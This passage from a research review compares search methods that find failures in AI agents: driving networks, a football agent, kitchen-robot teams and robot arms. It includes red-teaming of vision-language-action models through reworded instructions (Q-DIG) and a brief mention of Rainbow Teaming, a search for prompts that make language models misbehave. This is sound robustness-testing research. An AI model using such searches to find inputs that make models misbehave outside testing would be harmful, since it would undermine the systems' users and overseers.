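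An outcome axis would have made this comparison much harder. Suppose the axis were the car's average distance from the lane centre, and one road produced a distance of 0.2 metres in BeamNG and 0.8 metres in Udacity. The road would occupy different cells in the two maps. A cell-by-cell comparison would then involve different sets of roads, and could not show whether a difference came from the simulators or from the roads. The researchers could still have compared the runs road by road, without a grid. They could also have kept each road in the cell assigned by its BeamNG run, but that would have made one simulator's result a fixed label for the road.

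The one-bend roads also show how much two settings can leave out. All of these roads had nearly the same coordinates, yet the car failed on half of them. Unless the simulator was erratic, something else about the roads made the difference, such as where the bend came. The search targeted difficult roads, so a driver should not expect to crash on half of all one-bend roads.

### Where a strong football team goes wrong

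A team can concede a goal without making a mistake, because some positions are hopeless for any team. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) therefore needed a score that separates bad play from bad positions. Their method, MADRID, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero's developers had trained it for 45 days on a large computing cluster, and it beat earlier programs by a wide margin.

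A scenario in this search is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the ball and of 20 players. (The game's own software controls the goalkeepers.) From there the teams play for at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game, and stop if anyone scores. MADRID plays each position with two different teams on the attacking side, first a reference team and then TiZero itself. TiZero also plays the other side both times. The score is an estimate of regret, which is how much better a team could have done than TiZero did:

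estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team in the brackets scores, −1 if the second team scores, and 0 if nobody does. The game involves chance, so MADRID averages over four repeats. If the reference team scores in three of its four games and the fourth is goalless, the first term is 0.75. If TiZero, starting from the same position, concedes twice and the other two games are goalless, the second term is −0.5, and the estimated regret is 1.25. If the position is so good that any team would score, both terms are 1 and the regret is zero.

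True regret compares TiZero with the best possible team, which is not available. With enough repeats, an estimate based on a weaker reference team can be too low but not too high, so a low score may mean that both teams played badly. With only four repeats, luck can also make the estimate too high, and a cell that keeps its highest score will tend to keep these overestimates.

The archive used two kinds of setting as its axes. One was the ball's starting position, with the pitch divided into 160 cells. The other was the reference team, which was either one of 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training or one of three simple scripted teams. Together they gave the archive 8,160 cells.

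Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is stronger than the reference teams from ordinary positions. The second kept an archive with the same cells as MADRID's but drew every new position at random instead of altering stored ones. It matched MADRID at first and then fell behind, which is good evidence that altering stored positions helped.

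The reference team did better than TiZero in about 90 percent of the positions that MADRID stored, and scored in about 70 percent. The search selected positions for this result, so these figures don't mean that TiZero is usually the weaker team, but they do show that it has weaknesses in more than one part of the pitch. Regret was highest where the attacking side started with the ball near the opponent's goal, and later versions of TiZero exposed more serious weaknesses than earlier ones.

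To find out what TiZero was doing wrong, the researchers watched the games with the highest regret. They saw five recurring errors:

- It passed to players who were clearly offside.
- It shot at its own goal without being under pressure.
- It tried to block slow-moving opponents rather than tackle them, and let them walk past.
- It shot from narrow angles when a small adjustment would have opened up the goal.
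- It kept the ball when a teammate was better placed to score.

None of these errors is an axis of the archive. A player can only be offside in the opponent's half, where narrow shots also happen, so offside passes and narrow shots may be candidates for the same cells. TiZero's weakness against slow opponents could worsen its score from many parts of the pitch and so fill many cells. People had to sort the failures by kind because the archive only recorded where they happened.

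The fixed starting positions made that sorting easier because the researchers could watch TiZero and the reference team play on from the same position and see where their choices differed. In one position, TiZero passes to an offside player and gives away a free kick, while the reference team runs straight at the goal and scores.

### Eight ways to word an instruction

A scenario's settings can also be words. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents MADRID alongside Rainbow Teaming, a similar search for prompts that make language models misbehave. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Rainbow Teaming to robots that follow written instructions. Such a robot may push a can when told to "push Coke can" but fail when told to nudge the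 soda can gently.

Their method, Q-DIG, keeps the robot's task the same and varies only the instruction. The archive has a single axis with eight cells, one for each style of wording:

- needless step-by-step instructions
- rare or technical words
- a tone suited to a human listener
- vague adverbs such as "carefully"
- extra detail about how to act
- long-winded phrasing
- slang
- references to senses the robot may lack

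GPT-4o assigns each instruction to a style from its text, without running the robot. Style is therefore a setting axis by the test used for the other archives, although a language model's judgement is harder to reproduce than a measurement of curvature.

Q-DIG begins with the original instruction. At each step it picks a stored instruction and asks the language model, which also sees an image of the scene, to rewrite it in a chosen style. The robot then attempts the task several times with the new wording. Unlike most failure archives, this one doesn't keep the instruction with the most failures. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score is

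p(1 − p)

This score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time. Srikanth and colleagues chose it because an instruction that always fails may be unrealistic or no longer describe the task. They rescaled the scores so the maximum is 1. For the task of putting a bowl on a cabinet, seven of the eight styles scored 0.84 or more, and the eighth, vague adverbs, scored 0.64. A score of 0.64 corresponds to a success rate of either 20 or 80 percent, so a designer cannot tell from the score alone whether adverbs are a serious or a minor problem.

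Some of the wordings also caused failures on a real robot. A robot arm pushed a can successfully in nine of ten attempts with the original instruction but failed all ten with one of Q-DIG's rewordings. After the researchers trained it further on other Q-DIG instructions, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the same rewording. In a separate comparison, 40 participants ranked Q-DIG's instructions as more human-like than those of two other methods, but their ratings on a seven-point scale were not significantly higher for Q-DIG than for the simpler of the two.

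That simpler method, Rephrase, prompts a language model to reword the original instruction. The other, Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), gives the model earlier instructions that caused failures and prompts it for more. In the LIBERO simulator, Q-DIG's instructions covered 97 percent of the eight styles on average, compared with 36 percent for Rephrase and 33 percent for ERT. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, the figures were 91, 39 and 33 percent.

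### Why coverage cannot choose the axes

Q-DIG's lead in coverage is hard to interpret because Q-DIG targeted the eight styles, while Rephrase and ERT never received the list. The gap shows that a search can fill these cells if it aims at them, but not that they are the right cells to use.

The results are less clear on measures that don't use the eight styles. The three methods' instructions were about equally diverse in wording according to BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases. Q-DIG's were more diverse in meaning, which the researchers compared using numerical representations of the sentences. They also trained robot models on each method's instructions and tested them on the original instructions and on unseen ones from all three methods. The last three columns of the table give the success rates in LIBERO.

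| Source of extra training instructions | Coverage of styles | BLEU diversity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.9 | 76.8 | 33.9 |
| Rephrase | 0.363 | 0.963 | 55.8 | 82.6 | 42.5 |
| ERT | 0.325 | 0.951 | 87.3 | 82.4 | 36.8 |
| Q-DIG | 0.972 | 0.947 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 49.4 |

Q-DIG had the highest coverage of the eight styles, but its instructions weren't always the most useful. It was clearly best for GR00T N1.6, but ERT, with a third of the coverage, was better for OpenVLA-OFT, and the three methods tied for π0.5. In SimplerEnv, Rephrase gave the best result, 60.5 percent compared with 52.2 for Q-DIG, although Q-DIG came first once the researchers left out a task that the original robot model could barely do. These results don't rank the axes either, because success after training depends on more than the variety of the instructions, but they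 do show that high coverage can't replace an outside test.

The problem applies to any archive. In the driving example with three causes, the twelve failures fill all four cells whether the tester pairs curvature with fog or with time of day. Coverage is therefore 100 percent for both grids, although the grid with fog separates the causes much better. This is because coverage is the share of cells that are filled, regardless of what caused the failures in them.

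Scoring a search on its own grid is reasonable when every method is trying to fill the same cells, as in the comparison of MADRID with the search that filled the same archive from random positions. To compare axes, a tester would have to change only the axes, keep the search the same, and judge the results by a measure based on neither grid. Zhao and colleagues used such a measure in their tests of robots in varied scenes. The axes of their archive were network activations, but they used a separate vision network to measure how different the scenes looked. By that measure, their method found more varied scenes than random changes or a search that only maximised failures. Neither alternative used an archive, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain settings, such as the camera's position, would have worked as well as the activations.

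## Search experiments with archives of observed behaviour

An archive indexed by outcomes lets a tester look for failures at every landing speed, or under every division of work, without knowing which settings produce those outcomes. But the tester has to run a scenario to find out which cell it belongs in. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which outcome the tester measures and when during the run.

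### A lander, a walking robot and a taxi

Mazouni and colleagues searched for failures in three trained agents. They limited each search to 5,000 tests and sorted its results into a grid of 50 by 50 cells.

| Agent | Scenario parameters | Archive axes | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Two numbers for the force on the spacecraft at the start | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | The lander crashes or leaves the screen |
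| Bipedal Walker | 15 numbers for the types of obstacle on the course | Position relative to the goal and tilt of the body, averaged over the run | The robot's body hits the ground |
| Taxi | Starting positions of taxi and passenger, and the destination | Number of actions before the pick-up, and from there to the drop-off | The taxi hits a wall or takes an illegal action |

They compared MAP-Elites with novelty search, random testing and MDPFuzz, an existing tool that favours scenarios in which the agent passes through unfamiliar sequences of states. MAP-Elites scored a scenario higher the less reward the agent collected. The researchers ran every search with ten random seeds and reported medians. The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing did.

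| Agent | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

This count treats every distinct scenario that makes the agent fail as a separate fault, so two almost identical pushes that cause the same crash count as two faults. The number of grid cells containing a failure is a better measure of variety, although it favours searches designed to fill those cells. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more cells with failures than random testing, and novelty search filled 138 percent more. Both differences appeared only after about 2,000 tests. On the other two agents, no method differed significantly from random testing on this measure. The extra failures MAP-Elites found there were mostly more examples of behaviour that random testing had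 also found.

### Varied landings, similar crashes

Mazouni and colleagues also measured variety without the grid. They took the final state of each failed run and calculated its average distance from the three most similar final states. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites and novelty search had found many more failing behaviours than random testing, but their average distance was up to 30 percent smaller.

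The researchers explain that the axes describe the first contact with the ground, while the crash may come later. A lander that touches down away from the landing pad still has to reach it. Suppose one lander touches down gently on the far left and another comes down hard nearer the middle, and both then hit the same ridge on the way to the pad. The two runs end in nearly the same state but belong in different cells. If one fault makes the agent steer into the ridge, the archive has spread that fault across two cells. Axes measured at the moment of the crash would probably have put both runs in one cell.

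The number of failures may also explain part of the drop. Points scattered over the same region lie closer together when there are more of them. Tripling the number of points reduces the average distance to near neighbours by about 42 percent in two dimensions and 31 percent in three. MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing, so its crashes may have been just as widely scattered as those from random testing. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest faults, and its failure states were the furthest apart.

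Lunar Lander is also easy to test without a search, because its scenarios have only two parameters. Each component of the force ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, so a 50-by-50 grid of settings has squares 40 units wide. Testing the middle of each square would fill all 2,500 cells with half the budget. The resulting map would show which pushes the agent can handle, and a designer might find that more useful than a longer list of crashes.

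Random testing already comes close to an even sweep of the settings. If it draws the forces uniformly, 5,000 tests should reach about 86 percent of the squares, so an even sweep would find failures at about the same rate. MAP-Elites with outcome axes found about three times as many failures as random testing. This is indirect evidence that the outcome axes helped the search, but part of the gain may come from the score, since MAP-Elites keeps and copies the worst run in each cell. Search is more necessary in Bipedal Walker, where fifteen obstacle numbers with four possible values each give more than a billion courses. The gain there was 30 percent.

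### Which behaviour to measure

The researchers repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with three other pairs of axes, taken from a set of features that includes the force at the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and how much the robot jumps. MAP-Elites found 11.5 to 30 percent more faults than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer faults than random testing to 90 percent more.

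Novelty search is more sensitive than MAP-Elites to the choice of axes because nothing else guides it. If the measured behaviour has little to do with falling over, the search uses its simulations to find new ways of walking safely. MAP-Elites also compares the rewards of scenarios in the same cell, which steers it towards failure even when the axes are poorly chosen. Mazouni and colleagues therefore recommend methods that use both a score and a measure of behaviour. Their simulations contained no randomness, so the results don't show how well either method works when one scenario can end in several ways.

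The choice of axes had little effect on the variety of the failures. With all four pairs of axes, MAP-Elites and novelty search filled about as many cells with failures as random testing did, and the spread of the final failure states was within 11 percent of the spread under random testing. This may be because the features are averages over the whole run. A robot that walks normally for hundreds of steps and then falls has about the same average tilt whether it trips over a stump or drops into a pit.

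### Kitchens indexed by who does the work

The cooking experiment in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* uses team outcomes. A robot and a simulated person have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for them to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a counter. A neural network trained on levels from the game *Overcooked* generates the kitchen layouts, and a repair program ensures that both players can reach everything they need.

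One archive's three axes were the differences between robot and human in onions handled, dishes handled and soups delivered. A kitchen where the robot does all the work falls at one end of each axis, and one where the work is split evenly falls in the middle. To look for failures, the researchers compared two robots in each kitchen, one that always knew the person's next step and one that had to infer it from the person's movements. The score was the difference in the teams' performance, so kitchens that are slow for any team score low, much as hopeless football positions do in MADRID.

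Two of the kitchens found this way show different faults. In one, the simulated person picks up an onion just as the robot puts the last onion in the pot. The person has nowhere to put theirs but walks to the pot anyway, blocking the robot's path. The fault is in the program that simulates the person. In the other kitchen, the two get stuck in a narrow corridor. The simulator moves both at random to free them, and the person happens to step back towards the onions. The robot infers that the person wants an onion and fails to make way, although the person is trying to reach the dishes. This fault is in how the robot interprets movement. The archive kept both kitchens because they were in different cells, but the workload axes don't show what went wrong in each, so the researchers had to watch the runs to find out.

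The random moves could produce different divisions of work in the same kitchen, so the researchers simulated each kitchen 50 times. They used the median because a mean could make opposite runs look like an even split. Repeated simulation is part of the work that outcome axes require, although the score needed repeats too.

### When the person changes, so does the cell

A kitchen's place in such an archive also depends on the simulated person. To see how much, the researchers made the person act at random some of the time, measured the outcomes again and compared them with the kitchens' original positions. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that all kitchens kept their order along the axis. The first three columns come from the archive of failures. The last two come from another archive, which they indexed by two measures of teamwork, the share of time both players were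 active and the time they spent stuck.

| Random human actions | Onions | Dishes | Soups | Both active | Time stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Even with no added noise, the correlations are below 1 because the random moves that free stuck players differ from run to run. When one action in ten was random, the kitchens' order on the dishes and soups axes was only moderately similar to the original. A setting axis, such as the number of pots, would have a correlation of 1 in every row.

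The researchers then tested 12 of the kitchens with 27 people, who controlled the human character from a keyboard. In simulation, three of these kitchens had produced an even workload, three an uneven workload, three good teamwork and three poor teamwork. The differences largely appeared with human players too. In the uneven kitchens, the gap between person and robot was larger for onions handled and soups delivered, but not significantly larger for dishes. Both players were active for more of the time in the kitchens with good simulated teamwork.

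Kitchens that the archive had separated by time stuck looked alike on that axis when real people played in them, because real people quickly stepped aside, while the simulated person had ignored the robot and blocked it. An outcome axis can therefore reflect a weakness of the simulated person as much as a property of the robot, and a tester should check it with real people before treating its cells as different kinds of robot failure.

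In the archive of teamwork, where the outcomes are hard to reach, search filled more cells than random sampling. After 10,000 kitchens, CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites that learns which changes improve the archive, had filled 624 cells, compared with 563 for random sampling. The difference was small but consistent over five runs of each method. Many of the additional kitchens had narrow corridors with dead ends, which random sampling rarely produced. This archive kept the best-performing kitchen in each cell rather than the worst, so the cell counts measure the range of outcomes the search reached, not its ability to find failures.

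### Feedback from how a car drives

A search can use observed behaviour without keeping a grid. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by changing the routes and speeds of other vehicles. Their program compares the way Apollo drove in a new test with the way it drove in earlier ones:

1. It cuts the record of the run into overlapping one-second windows and summarises the car's motion in each, using eight statistics such as the mean and the variance.
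2. It sorts the windows into ten clusters of similar motion. A run becomes a string of cluster numbers, which might stand for braking, turning or waiting.
3. It measures how far the new string is from each stored one:

distance = (positions that differ + difference in length) / length of the longer string

If one string has ten entries and another has eight, and they differ in three of the first eight positions, the distance is (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. The program keeps a test as a parent for later tests if it is more than 0.4 away from every stored run, or if it came closer to a violation than its parent did. It saves failed tests in a separate list, where no failure can overwrite another. The experiment therefore measures how well outcomes guide a search, but doesn't test whether an archive can separate failures with different causes.

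A violation meant that the car collided with something, illegally crossed a line or didn't reach its destination. The researchers sorted the violations by hand, according to what the car did and why. In one kind, Apollo treats a slow vehicle as if it were parked. In another, it overtakes through the oncoming lane although a lane in its own direction is empty. BehAVExplor found 16 kinds, including every kind the other methods found. AV-Fuzzer found 12, random testing found 10, and SAMOTA, a search that uses learned predictions of test results, found 8.

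Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the behaviour feedback by removing it and leaving the rest of the program in place. The table gives the averages of five 12-hour runs.

| Driving task | Violations, with feedback | Without feedback | Random testing | Kinds, with feedback | Without feedback | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across a junction | 63.6 | 68.8 | 37.8 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
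| Left turn | 78.0 | 87.8 | 34.4 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Following a lane | 50.2 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Changing lanes | 51.6 | 66.0 | 38.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

(For changing lanes with feedback, the paper prints a total of 61.6 violations, but its separate counts add up to 51.6.)

Without the feedback, the program found more violations on every task but fewer kinds of violations. It found 1.7 to 3.8 times as many violations as random testing, but slightly fewer kinds. A search that only tries to get closer to a violation evidently keeps finding the same ones.

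This is good evidence that outcomes can guide a search to different failures, because the two versions of the program differ only in the feedback. The labels are not fully independent of that feedback, since the researchers sorted violations partly by how the car behaved, which the program also tried to vary. But they also considered why the violations happened, and some of the kinds, such as wrong predictions of another vehicle's route, are close to causes. The experiment bypassed Apollo's sensors by giving it the true positions of objects, so it could not find faults in perception.

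The length of the window also affected how many kinds of violation the search found. On the junction task, windows of 1, 5, 10 and 15 frames led to 5, 7, 10 and 8 kinds, respectively. A single frame records the car's motion at only one instant, so it misses how that motion changes over a second of driving.

### Conflicts before collisions

*From Conflicts to Collisions* describes another way to stop a search from repeating one kind of crash. Apollo's car is in conflict with another vehicle if the two reach the same place within three seconds of each other. The number of conflicts depends partly on how Apollo drives, so it is an outcome rather than a scenario setting.

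The search has two stages. The first looks for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible. If two vehicles pass the same place up to 15 seconds apart, the program speeds up or slows down the other vehicle to narrow the gap. After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and adjusts the other vehicles' speeds around the time of a conflict to turn it into a collision.

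Each method ran 1,600 tests per run on a straight road with two other vehicles. The table gives averages. For the two-stage method, the average is over three runs, which found 9, 12 and 11 collision types. MOSAT is a rival search method that changes whole sequences of manoeuvres at once.

| Method | Collisions | Collision types |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
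| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions as the two-stage search but fewer than half as many types. It scores a scenario by how close the vehicles came, so it keeps breeding from the same near miss. A scenario with several conflicts gives a search several starting points. In one, a car changed lanes and then drove straight on, and conflicted with Apollo at different places and times. Small changes to that scenario produced three types of collision. On an unrestricted city map, the two-stage search found 13 types on average, compared with 11 for Legend, a method that builds its scenarios from accident reports.

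These results don't test an outcome axis, because the search used the number of conflicts as its score. Five conflicts of one kind would score higher than three of different kinds. The researchers assigned the collision types by hand afterwards, based on the vehicles' paths and actions. They list five kinds of conflict, including merging and crossing paths, but the program only distinguishes an obstructed path from other conflicts. An archive with the kind of conflict as an axis would test directly whether storing different kinds separately produces more varied collisions.

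### What the robot inferred

Collision types and workloads describe what an agent did. When a robot assigns probabilities to a person's goals, those probabilities also record what it inferred, which can separate failures that look the same from outside. Bhatt and colleagues used this record in a task where a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The robot tries to infer which package the person is going to so that it can choose a different one. The axis is the highest probability that the robot gave, at any time in the run, to a package other than the person's real goal.

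Nikolaidis explains that this axis makes a search look both for delays caused by wrong inferences and for delays that occur even though the robot inferred the goal correctly. Bhatt and colleagues recorded a value of only 0.3 for the delay in which the arm came close to its joint limits and had to plan again, so the axis separates it from delays in which the robot was nearly certain of a wrong goal.

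The separation isn't perfect. In another of Bhatt and colleagues' scenarios, from their archive of path lengths and waiting times, the person was heading for package 2. The robot would have gone to package 2 if the person's goal was either 1 or 3, and those two goals together were more probable than goal 2. So it set off for package 2 and later had to turn back, which caused a long delay.

Suppose the probabilities were 0.35 for package 1, 0.35 for package 3 and 0.30 for package 2. The robot would have acted on a wrong inference, with the wrong goals at a combined probability of 0.70, but the axis records only the highest single value, 0.35, which would put the scenario close to the one with the joint limits. Adding up the probabilities of all wrong goals would separate the two scenarios better in this case. A high value can also be misleading, because it shows that the robot favoured a wrong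 goal at some point, but not that it lost time as a result.

The two archives for this task also differed in how hard they were to fill. Plain MAP-Elites did about as well as the two methods that used a neural network to predict results when the axes were path length and waiting time, but significantly worse when they were package distance and wrong-goal probability. Bhatt and colleagues think it did well with path length and waiting time because small shifts in the packages' positions easily change the length of the robot's path. The probability of a wrong goal may respond less predictably. If so, an axis that is informative about causes can also be hard for a simple search to cover.

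The researchers reproduced four of the failures with a real robot arm by having a person copy the simulated movements, so these were not just products of the simulator. Some other failures came from errors in the simulation. For example, the real arm could reach some package positions that the simulated arm could not.

### Network activations as axes

Many robots don't keep an explicit list of goals and probabilities. For robots controlled by large neural networks, Zhao and colleagues used the network's activations at the start of a run as archive axes. Their method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that describe the scene and keeps the instruction fixed. If the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate, a repair program moves the objects close enough together to match.

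The robot attempts each scene four times. The scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if all four fail. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted scenes that the robot can sometimes manage, so that it could learn from its own successes.

The archive has 100 by 100 cells, but a search of 3,200 attempts covers only 800 scenes, so it can fill at most 8 percent of the cells. With so many empty cells, failures with different causes are less likely to overwrite one another, but failures with the same cause can easily spread over many cells. The two axes also capture only about half of the variation in the activations, so the compression could discard a difference that matters for a failure.

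Activations at the first step are quicker to obtain than most outcomes, because a tester has to run the network for only one step. A program could therefore use them to pick out scenes for empty cells before testing those scenes in full, almost as it can with settings, although Q-DEG doesn't do this.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes around the standard scenes and with a search that only maximised failures. They measured the variety of the scenes by passing the first image of each through DINOv2, a vision network that gives similar numbers to images with similar content, and averaging the distances between pairs of outputs. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for all three robot models tested. For the most robust model, π0.5, Q-DEG also found more usable failures than the search that only maximised failures.

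The image measure is separate from the archive's axes but closely related to them. The activations at the first step depend largely on what the robot's cameras show then, so a search that varies the activations will tend to vary the images too. Varied images also don't guarantee varied faults, since a robot that always reaches too far to the left could fail in the same way in front of many different backgrounds.

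Drawing all 25 numbers uniformly from their full ranges easily produced visual variety, but the scenes were often so strange that the robot failed every time. With the model π0-FAST, this sampling produced no scenes in which the robot sometimes succeeded, compared with an average of 29 such scenes with OpenVLA-OFT.

The researchers also trained each robot model further on its successful attempts in the scenes from each method. They then tested it on the standard tasks and on unseen scenes from all three methods. The table gives the average success rate over these four test sets, in percent.

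| Robot model | No further training | Random changes | Failures only | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| π0.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Training on Q-DEG's scenes gave the best average for every model. The largest gain was for π0.5 on Q-DEG's own unseen scenes, where success rose from 38.0 to 81.8 percent. On the other two methods' scenes, the robot trained with Q-DEG had the highest success rate in three of the six combinations of robot model and test set. Success on the standard tasks fell by 2.4 to 7.2 percentage points. On a real arm, the robot trained with Q-DEG reached for the correct bowl more consistently, while the others often moved to the same wrong places.

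Neither rival method kept an archive, so the gains in training could come from having any archive, rather than from indexing it by observed behaviour. A comparison with an archive indexed by two of the 25 scene parameters, such as camera height and bowl position, could have tested this with the same score, repair program and number of attempts.

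## Experiments that change the axes and keep the search the same

A few research groups have run the same search program on the same task several times, changing only the archive's axes. These experiments come closest to directly comparing settings with outcomes as axes. Their results are easy to misread because changing the axes also changes the grid, and most of the usual scores depend on the grid.

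### One robot arm and three archives

Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched their joystick task with three sets of axes. The first archive used two settings, the distance between two bottles and the human variation in the joystick input. The second kept the distance but replaced human variation with an outcome, the user's estimated rationality. The third used human variation again, with three bottles on the table.

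They tried three methods on each archive: random sampling, MAP-Elites and CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that looks for the single worst scenario. Random sampling and CMA-ES keep no archive, so the researchers sorted the scenarios from both into the same grids afterwards. Each method ran five times per archive, with 10,000 scenarios per run. The table gives the average coverage in percent.

| Archive axes | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
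|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and human variation, two bottles | 48.4 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Distance and human variation, three bottles | 41.9 | 34.5 | 57.4 |

With two bottles, MAP-Elites led random sampling by 14.6 percentage points when the axis was human variation and by 40.5 points when it was rationality. This interaction, in which the effect of the method depends on the axes, was highly significant. CMA-ES filled fewer cells than random sampling on the human-variation grids but slightly more on the rationality grid, so testing only one pair of axes would have given a misleading ranking of the methods.

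The table is much weaker evidence about which axes are better. Random sampling does not use the archive, so it drew its scenarios in exactly the same way for both two-bottle grids. The same kind of scenarios, with the same kind of failures among them, filled about 1,210 cells of one grid and about 560 of the other, so the drop from 48.4 to 22.3 percent comes entirely from the grid.

Random scenarios crowd together on both grids, but the distortion is worse for rationality. A single waypoint off the straight line can make the user look irrational, so most random users end up at the low end of the axis. Rationality, unlike human variation, also has no natural maximum, because a user who steers perfectly straight is infinitely rational. Fontaine and Nikolaidis stopped the axis at 1,000, and scenarios piled up there. The last column has 25 of the grid's 2,525 cells, so it can add at most one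 percentage point to coverage, however many different near-perfect users it contains. Ending the axis at 500 or 5,000 would have changed the coverage, even with the same robot and the same failures.

The stored scores are also inconclusive. Runs in the human-variation archive are slower on average, at 7.1 seconds compared with 6.4 seconds in the rationality archive (MAP-Elites' QD-score divided by the number of filled cells). But most columns of the rationality grid stand for users who steer better than a random user, and the robot tends to reach the bottle sooner with their help.

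### Adding a collision axis

In a separate test, Fontaine and Nikolaidis indexed the archive by two settings and an outcome. They put an obstacle between the robot and a single bottle, and compared their usual assistance program with policy blending, which moves the arm by a fixed mixture of the user's command and the robot's own. The settings were human variation and the sideways distance between the bottle and the obstacle. The outcome was whether the arm hit the obstacle, so each combination of settings had one cell for runs with a collision and one for runs without.

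The extra collision axis lets the archive keep both crashes and slow, safe runs. A collision ends the run, and the score is the time taken, so a crash after three seconds scores lower than a safe run that takes twelve. If the two settings were the only axes, the safe run would replace the crash in the archive.

Policy blending filled 69 percent of the grid and the usual program filled 47 percent. The usual program's coverage was lower largely because it hardly ever hit the obstacle, so the lower figure was a sign that it was safer. Its few collisions came from delays in the simulator.

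### Five archives for one driving network

DeepHyperion, by Zohdinasab and colleagues, is a more direct test because it covers settings, outcomes and mixtures of the two on a single driving network. The researchers ran ten searches of ten hours each for five pairs of features. The pairs were drawn from the number of turns, the tightest radius, the car's lane position (its average distance from the lane centre) and the variation in its steering. All the searches altered roads in the same way and used the same score, which was how close the car came to leaving its lane, so the axes affected only which roads survived to become parents.

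| Archive axes | Kind | Failing roads per run | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns and tightest radius | Settings | 143 | 60 |
| Turns and steering variation | Mixed | 140 | 64 |
| Lane position and tightest radius | Mixed | 161 | 43 |
| Lane position and turns | Mixed | 213 | 88 |
| Lane position and steering variation | Outcomes | 183 | 87 |

These totals count every failing road, including near-copies. The search found the most failures with a mixed pair of axes, and fewer with the two settings than with the two outcomes. However, runs with the same pair varied so much that this ranking is unreliable. The gap between the outcome pair and the setting pair is 40 failures, with a standard error of about 33, so it could easily be due to chance.

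Counting cells that contain a failure gives a clearer winner. The archive with two outcomes averaged 53.4 such cells, the most of any pair, while the lowest pair averaged 10.5. The lowest pair still produced at least about 140 failing roads, or at least 13 per failure cell.

Part of this difference comes from the grids. Zohdinasab and colleagues divided each axis into at most 25 steps, but the number of turns in a road can take only a few whole values. If no road has more than eight turns, the same failures can occupy at most 9 × 25 = 225 cells in a grid with turns on one axis, compared with 625 in a grid of two continuous measurements.

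The average distance from the lane centre also overlaps with the score, which depends on the greatest distance. A search for unusual lane positions will tend to push the car towards the edge, where failures happen. This guidance is useful, but it amounts to giving the search a second version of the score, so it doesn't show that outcomes in general guide a search better. The lane position also gives little information about why the car drifted.

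The same overlap weakens another of their findings. Zohdinasab and colleagues highlighted cells where more than 80 percent of the tested roads caused a failure and the estimate of that share was reasonably certain. These cells formed a clear region in the map of lane position and steering variation and in the map of lane position and tightest radius, but not in the map of turns and tightest radius. They suggest that behavioural features may therefore be better at describing the conditions for failure. But both maps with a clear region used lane position, and driving near the edge of the lane is close to the definition of failure.

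The choice of settings may also have put them at a disadvantage. Four assessors looked at pictures of roads and agreed on features that described them, such as the number and sharpness of the turns. The researchers then picked the measurements that best matched the assessors' ratings, with correlations of about 0.6. This is a sensible way to find features that people understand, but it doesn't favour features that cause this network to fail.

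### Six times as many failures from another pair of settings

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion on a second network, which reads handwritten digits. The axes were the boldness of the strokes, the gaps between them and the tilt of the digit. All three are settings, because they depend only on the image. They ran 30 one-hour searches with each pair of axes, starting from images of the digit 5.

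| Archive axes | Misread digits per run |
|---|---|
| Tilt and boldness | 7,292 |
| Gaps and boldness | 2,658 |
| Tilt and gaps | 1,163 |

One pair of settings thus led to about six times as many failures as another, and results varied much less between runs than in the driving experiment. The largest difference in the driving experiment, across settings, outcomes and mixtures, was a factor of about one and a half. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that choosing the right settings can matter more than choosing between settings and outcomes.

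The digit archives also had clear regions of likely failure, although they used no outcomes. For example, thin digits that leaned to the left were very likely to be misread. This description is more useful than anything lane position offers, because a developer could add such digits to the training data. It also fits the theoretical case for settings that identify a trigger.

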